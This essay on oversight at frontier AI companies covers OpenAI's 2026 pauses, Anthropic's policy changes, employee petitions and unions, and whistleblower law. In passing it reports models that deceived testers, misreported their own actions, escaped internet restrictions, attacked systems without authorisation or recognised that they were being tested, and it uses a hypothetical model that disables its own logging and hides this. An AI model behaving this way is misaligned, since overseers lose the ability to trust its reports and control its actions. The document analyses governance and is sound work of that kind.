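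OpenAI says the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was irrelevant, because only the responders and their managers could have prevented the attack.

### Changing the rule

Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. It withdrew that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

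Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, because a three-month pause by Anthropic would protect few people if a competitor with weaker safeguards released an equally dangerous model in the second month. Anthropic also changed its policy publicly, which is better than leaving a promise in place and quietly breaking it.

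But the change weakened the position of anyone inside the company who wants it to pause. Under the old policy, a researcher could tell an executive that the company had promised to pause. Now she has to persuade him that pausing is wise, and he can answer that a competitor is close behind. Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is, and billions of dollars in sales may depend on that judgment. Because Anthropic's whistleblowing channel covers only breaches of this policy, removing the promise also narrowed what employees can report through it.

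OpenAI has given itself a similar, more limited exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Several companies measure risk against their competitors in this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. For example, if one company's safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks and a competitor releases a model whose safeguards stop 80 percent, the first company could drop to 85 percent and still be more protective than the competitor. A third company could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards.

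A company can also keep a safety rule in place and publish a weaker one alongside it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the promise to halt development of models that reach the Critical level. Of the two documents, only the weaker one exposes OpenAI to penalties in California for violations. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

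### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI repeatedly stopped or delayed its own work in 2026, which is the best evidence that safety rules at AI companies sometimes hold back their work. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks. In limited internal use, the model had failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests.

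The next pause came quickly after a test result. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also told the US government, according to a White House official quoted by Axios.

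On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it tested smaller ones, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), named the Hugging Face incident first of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

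The Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop, because it requires the company to "halt further development" once a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it didn't. It paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, then restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September.

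Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that the stricter controls were the specification its rule required, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. Either way, OpenAI might not have paused anything without the rule, but management decided how much the rule covered and when the company had satisfied it.

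In late September OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Then, on 28 September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

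OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for this but thinks no private company should be trusted to make such decisions, because each has a strong financial reason to release the best model it can. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same underlying model, so it gave up a launch and some time, but not the whole investment.

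### Who made these decisions

Neither OpenAI's announcement of 7 August nor the press accounts establish who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In the announcement, OpenAI referred to the decision-makers only as "we". Under its framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision after the Safety Advisory Group gives its advice. Jain gave the reasons for shelving the model, which suggests that the safety team's results reached whoever decided.

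The Safety and Security Committee may have been involved. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). As of that September report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them. His testimony about two formal delays dates from May, so it can't refer to any of the decisions in August or September.

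Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the July letter in which AI company staff called for slower development. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" The timing fits, but the Hugging Face attack and the Astra test results could explain the pauses at least as well. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the letter, and the company endorsed it within hours. By August, staff who wanted a pause may have been asking for something at least some of their bosses already wanted.

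There is better evidence that employees' technical work mattered. Tests raised concerns about Astra, and measurements showed how often GPT-6.1 misreported its actions. Without these results, executives would have had much less reason to stop. But running an assigned test and reporting a bad result is different from objecting to a decision executives have already made, and none of the published accounts describes an employee who changed an executive's mind.

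### What a single decision can prove

A committee shows its independence only when it disagrees with management, and most decisions don't test that. Suppose executives plan ten launches and decide for their own reasons to delay two. A committee that approves whatever they want and a fully independent one that happened to agree with them each time would both end the year with two of ten models delayed, so you couldn't distinguish them by counting halted releases.

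Executives can have many reasons to stop a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra might have endangered the public, but it might also have embarrassed OpenAI in front of customers or invited a lawsuit. Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI wanted the publicity, as some people will assume. OpenAI's caution about this model also doesn't show how careful it was with others. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the Astra model already on sale had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, though it often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation.

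An overruled objection is just as hard to interpret. Suppose safety reviewers object to ten launches in a year, and later evidence shows that they were right about seven. An executive who overruled them only on the other three judged every case correctly. But an employee who worked on one of those three saw only that her warning was dismissed and the model shipped. She would have seen the same thing if the review process had been captured and the executive had overruled all ten objections.

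Toner, who left OpenAI's board after the November 2023 dispute, called the August pause a positive sign. As quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim should be for companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. The 2026 decisions are fairly good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes take that time by choice, but poor evidence that anyone could force it to.

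The two delays that Kolter described could be better evidence of the committee's independence if OpenAI published the details. The most useful details would be the launch date the executives had planned, what they told the committee when it asked for more time, and what changed in the model before release. If the committee held back a finished product for a month while the chief executive opposed the delay, that would be stronger evidence than all the pauses of August and September. Kolter testified that nobody pushed back, which suggests that no such dispute had taken place up to May 2026.

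## Collective pressure from employees

A chief executive can usually do without one researcher who threatens to resign over a launch, but probably not without 200. Acting together also doesn't undermine the company's internal channels or require anyone's permission, so it could make up for much of the dependence that weakens a lone objector. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful collective pressure can be when they helped to overturn their own board's decision to remove the chief executive. But they used that power to bring back the person the board was trying to hold to account.

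### Where the bargaining power comes from

The best AI researchers are scarce, and competitors want them. The Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) says that competition to hire in 2025 pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2026 alone, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

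Companies also worry about their reputation among potential hires. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks staff objections have often worked because companies fear their employees will decide they are "the bad guys." He wants more people to object, so he may overstate how often objections have worked.

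Some employees have much more of this power than others. A company has more to fear from losing an engineer who improves its next model than from losing a researcher who says the model isn't ready. The researcher who found the logging fault would gain a lot if the people who trained the model backed her.

Moving to a competitor hurts the old employer without necessarily making anyone safer. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, then resigned from Anthropic, making much the same complaint about both companies.

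### What weakens it

Acting together spreads the risk of retaliation. Suppose a company would dismiss five randomly chosen signatories of a letter. Each signatory has a 50 percent chance of losing her job if 10 people sign, but only a 1 percent chance if 500 do. If dismissal means forfeiting $10 million in unvested shares, the expected cost of signing falls from $5 million to $100,000. In practice the company would pick the organisers, so whoever writes the first draft gets much less protection.

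Having more employees sign a letter doesn't reduce the money each of them could lose if it succeeds. If the letter persuades the company to delay a launch and the share price falls by 3 percent, everyone with $10 million in shares loses $300,000. Employees who hold equity therefore share a reason to leave some demands out of the letter.

Dismissal can be much worse for employees on work visas. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. A famous researcher could find a sponsor in a week, but a junior one might not want to risk losing her job. No one knows how many people at AI companies keep quiet for this reason.

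Staff also need somewhere to find out what their colleagues think. At a company meeting, management sets the agenda and may prepare the answers. A Google DeepMind employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that leaders had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each. When staff raised the subject at town halls, the employee said, "We just got non-answers that the corporate comms team had come up with."

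AI systems may eventually weaken employees' position by doing their work. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But that doesn't show that Anthropic has replaced its engineers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 10,000 listed on LinkedIn by July 2026. For now, an engineer who directs a dozen AI agents might cause more disruption by stopping work than one who writes her own code. That would change if a manager could easily give the agents to someone else.

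### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. In their public statement, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them, but they gave no example.

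The directors had the legal authority to do this because they ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. Neither the staff nor the investors had a vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, heard the news shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

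On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board saying they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700, more than 90 percent of the staff. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then promised to match OpenAI employees' pay.

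The threat was credible because nearly everything OpenAI needed could have gone with the staff. Microsoft supplied the computing power, had a licence to much of the company's technology, and had not yet handed over all the money it had promised. If the directors had refused to give way, they would still have controlled the nonprofit, the company's name and its models, but they might have had almost no staff left.

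Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined, and the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left.

McCauley, whom an employee had once pulled aside to ask about the unapproved test in India, was one of the directors who left the board. Anyone at OpenAI who had planned to take a concern about Altman to the board had now seen directors lose their seats after acting against him.

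### Why more than 700 people signed

Money is the obvious explanation for why employees signed the letter. When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, after he returned. In this case, equity encouraged employees to sign because getting their demands met would protect the value of their shares.

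But many employees would probably have signed even if they had owned no shares. They had worked closely with Altman, expected the company to collapse without him, and had heard no good reason for his dismissal. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the day after the dismissal that the board had not fired Altman because of malfeasance or anything related to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. The directors may have had legal reasons for saying so little. Still, employees who knew only that Altman was gone, that their shares were in danger and that the board wouldn't explain itself had good reason to side with him.

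Some people may also have signed because it was riskier not to. When 700 of 770 people have signed, the rest are easy to identify, and by Monday it looked quite likely that Altman would return. Toner said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that staff were afraid to go against him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She had lost her seat in the dispute and had reason to defend the board, but her explanation could hold even if most signatories were not afraid.

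The number of signatures doesn't show which of these motives employees had or how many would have left. The signatories wrote that they "may" resign, and none had to follow through. Business Insider reported that December that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The staff were removing directors who could have stopped a dangerous model later, though on this account the directors had not dismissed Altman to stop one.

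### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research.

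That evening, a GitHub user copied a list of 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,224 by the next day. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

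Many of the signatories were senior leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement almost immediately. But 267 of the 1,134 people on the copied list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse, and some may have signed before they knew their employer approved. Still, if this many people wanted anonymity for a statement their bosses also signed, fewer would presumably put their names to a letter criticising those bosses.

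The long list of signatories also suggests more agreement than there was. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause."

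The results so far are mostly political. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some policymakers had echoed the signatories' concerns, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on AI models more capable than people. Amodei published an essay in September calling for the industry to slow down. President Trump called such appeals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to NV's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. None of these responses is the international effort that the signatories asked the US government to support.

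### Influence or cheap agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily endorse the statement because it didn't require them to do anything, such as delay a model, spend more on safety or let an employee stop anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, said that the signatories were "softpedaling" the danger. In August Axios observed that the leading companies had all settled on the "more anodyne term" pacing, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

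The mild wording was partly deliberate. Zvi, who supports the statement, thinks much stronger wording would have lost signatures. The companies also have a fair reason to address the government, since a developer that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful one. A joint statement shows researchers at each company that their competitors share the worry, which they would need to know first before slowing down together.

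A better test is what a company does when pacing would limit its own freedom. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that autumn that would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. Each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI. Wiblin thinks the government would find it very hard to halt training under these rules, although he accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration too much discretion.

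After heavy criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft at length, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. This suggests that the company's endorsement in July had settled little, and that criticizing a specific clause can get a company to change it. A general statement was unlikely to do that, even with 1,224 signatures.

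### Axios's reports of dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 October 2026, Curi described elite researchers challenging executives and changing company policy. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's shift from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California.

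OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but said that the pace of its technology's progress "ultimately drives our policy positions." Other people close to the companies pointed to the public backlash against AI and said that executives now expected regulation and wanted to shape it. Most of Curi's sources are anonymous, and those who claim influence have an interest in exaggerating it. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which shows that at least one person on the administration's side believed the researchers had power. A White House official, by contrast, called the company an incredible partner.

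The donation is the most convincing example, because the decision was specific, an executive reversed it, and researchers had objected beforehand. Their objections may not have been the only reason for the reversal. Curi also notes that OpenAI's tolerance has limits, since it dismissed three safety researchers the day before her report. All three had signed the July statement, but more than 300 colleagues who also signed it kept their jobs, so signing alone probably doesn't explain the dismissals.

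Axios reported on 24 November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies could safely release their most capable unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the debate had extended to whether the companies should keep training new models. Some insiders thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

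IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen its security.

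Two dozen people are a tiny share of the roughly 16,000 who work at the two companies, and "familiar with internal discussions" could include former staff or outsiders. So the report is good evidence of a serious ongoing argument, but not of how many employees are on each side. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist have both publicly called for slower development, so the argument is not simply between staff and management.

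These sources also had to speak individually and anonymously. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees," but anyone who accepted his invitation would lose their anonymity. An Anthropic employee might also worry about the effect on colleagues' savings. The company's shares fell below their listing price for the first time on the morning that Axios published its article. The article may have been unrelated to the fall, but now that the company is listed, staff can see how the share price moves whenever a colleague speaks out.

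### Petitions and a union at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office have gone furthest towards forming a permanent organisation. Their main complaint is about who uses Google's models, not whether the models are safe. In 2025 Google dropped a promise to keep its AI out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees objected, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

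Earlier that year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a joint letter asking for limits on military AI, but Google still made its deal. The employees wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in," as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show what their colleagues wanted. The organisers also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They discussed "research strikes," in which staff would stop work that significantly improves products such as the Gemini assistant.

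Google DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. It told staff that whether they joined a union would not affect how it treated them, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, which draws on *The Guardian*. Some staff may doubt this assurance. In 2024, Google dismissed 28 employees who had protested against its contract with the Israeli government, and a former DeepMind researcher is suing over what he calls an unfair dismissal for similar protests. Google disputes his claims.

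After the talks went badly, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a *Wired* report, quotes a union officer as saying that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith. By 1 December staff expected a vote covering about 1,200 people, and the organisers interviewed for Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) were still speaking anonymously.

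Unlike a petition, a union would give its members officials whom Google doesn't employ and a meeting that managers have to attend. But unless Google agrees to go further, British law only requires it to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so it could decline to discuss military contracts or an unsafe model if the unions raised them.

DeepMind's organisers hope to be the first to unionise a frontier AI developer. Another union, Prospect, won the right to speak to Google's British staff days after new rules on workplace access took effect, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

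### When acting together helps

Imagine that 200 colleagues, including most of the people who trained the model, support the researcher who found the logging fault. They ask the vice-president to postpone the launch by ten days so that she can repeat her tests. He has the power to agree, a short delay would barely affect the value of anyone's shares, and he can't dismiss the whole training team. These are probably the best conditions for collective pressure. The pressure would be stronger if the organisers kept the names private until enough people had signed, because nobody would have to be the first to sign publicly.

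If the colleagues demand that the company abandon the model, they risk their own wealth along with the company's. Many would rather sign something vaguer. They would also need to know about the fault. If confidentiality rules keep the transcripts within one team, the other signatories have to take her word for it. The vice-president can then tell them she has misread the data.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees could have brought the company to a halt during the dispute over Sam Altman's firing, but they depended on its leaders for nearly everything they knew about the dispute, and the directors told them almost nothing.

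## What the law protects

Suppose the vice-president launches the model with the logging fault unfixed, then dismisses the researcher for objecting. Almost everywhere in the United States, employment is "at will," meaning that a company may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a particular law forbids it. Most laws against retaliation protect people who report lawbreaking. Selling a model that switches off its own logging may not be illegal, so in many states the researcher would have no clear claim.

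The staff who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained about this gap, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that it is still open. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like hers, which discourages everyone still at the company from objecting.

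### Why telling only the company can forfeit protection

Even when a company breaks the law, a worker can lose legal protection by reporting it to managers first. Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty about possible breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but he had not told the securities regulator, the SEC, before he lost his job. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, as Fox Rothschild's *Justices Say Dodd-Frank's Whistleblower Protections Cover Only Those Who Report to SEC* recounts. The justices relied on the Act's definition of a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

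Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover people who have reported only inside their company. They make the majority of whistleblower reports, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank*. Suppose the researcher's employer has told investors that its models cannot disable their monitoring. If she emails her manager on Monday, loses her job on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday, she cannot sue under Dodd-Frank over the firing. If she had written to the SEC on Tuesday, she could have sued for twice her lost pay. A worker who follows the company's advice to start with her manager therefore takes a legal risk she may not have been told about.

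The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal reports too, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*. It mainly covers publicly traded companies, so Anthropic's staff gained its protection when the company listed in November 2026, and OpenAI's staff largely still lack it. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank both deal with fraud and securities violations, so neither helps a worker who reports a dangerous model if the company has told investors the truth about it.

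### Whom California's law covers

California filled part of the gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large frontier developers have extra duties.

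SB 53's new protections apply only to a "covered employee," someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The safety researcher presumably qualifies, but a product engineer who finds the same fault may not. Because the company assigns the jobs, it has some control over who qualifies. If it had moved the researcher to product work a month earlier, she might not have had these protections when she found the fault.

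She also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk," or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

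- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The provision excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so it does not cover many objections to military use. The executive OpenAI dismissed in January would probably have struggled to use it too, because a danger to children can be grave without threatening 50 people in one incident.

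The transparency rules are easier to apply. State law now requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The logging fault comes close to this definition. The model switched off its logging during ordinary programming tasks and omitted this from its summary, but lawyers could dispute whether that materially increased a catastrophic risk.

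A covered employee may tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Contact with METR figured in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking to the government or a manager. It would therefore protect a product engineer who reported that the company had broken its published framework, but not one who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no rule.

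### What SB 53 takes out of the company's hands

The right to report to the attorney general does the most to reduce a worker's dependence on her employer, because the company doesn't pay or supervise the person who receives her report. A frontier developer may not adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents such a report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still calls the law a step forward, partly because staff need reminders of their rights.

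SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The worker must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. That would satisfy the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not, but it would fall short of the clear and convincing standard, which lawyers often put at roughly 75 percent.

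An employee can ask a court to block her dismissal while her case continues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers, which matters to someone who has just lost her salary. But the order can't stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct, so most disputes will be about what counts as unrelated.

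Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees and give each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, so they need a way to reply to people whose names they don't know. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. This is an improvement for a board that otherwise hears mostly from the chief executive, though AIWI found that OpenAI's written policy left out several of the law's requirements.

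The company still designs the process, chooses the investigator and decides how to respond. SB 53 does not require an independent investigator, set a deadline for finishing the investigation or provide an appeal. A researcher who reports the fault six days before a launch might not get her first update until more than three weeks after the launch, and the directors might not see her report for almost three months. The law also does not entitle her to the compute for two thousand tests.

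The lack of compute could weaken her legal position. She may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. With 3 bad transcripts out of 40, she probably has reasonable cause to think the model disables its logging. To show that this could lead to a catastrophe, she might need the experiments her manager refused.

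Going to the attorney general won't necessarily stop the launch either, because SB 53 gives him no new power to halt a model. It lets him seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this category. From January 2027 he must publish anonymised yearly figures on the employee reports he has reviewed, which will give the public its first official measure of how often staff use this route.

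### The pending federal bill and other protections

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category would help the researcher most, because she wouldn't need to find a law that the company had broken or predict 50 deaths.

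In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next term. The bill has supporters in both parties.

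Some workers may already have broader rights than Grassley's bill would give them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. New York's RAISE Act will regulate frontier developers from January 2027, but workers there can already rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a whistleblower law that covers companies in general. Illinois has a general whistleblower law too.

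| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act | The attorney general, federal authorities and some people in the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal AI law, failures to respond to a specific danger | The federal government and people in the company |
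| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Lawbreaking and substantial, specific dangers to the public | A supervisor or a public body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Lawbreaking and substantial, specific dangers to the public | Managers, directors or a public body |

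New York and Illinois protect workers who report dangers that break no law, whether or not their jobs involve safety, and don't require them to predict 50 deaths. On paper, a safety researcher in Manhattan is therefore better protected in some ways than one in San Francisco, although most leading American developers are based in California.

The order of reporting also matters in New York, but unlike Dodd-Frank, the state's law generally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. There are exceptions, such as for an imminent and serious danger. Without a lawyer, few workers there who found both an investor fraud and a safety hazard would work out that they might need to report the hazard to their manager first and the fraud to the SEC before the manager retaliates.

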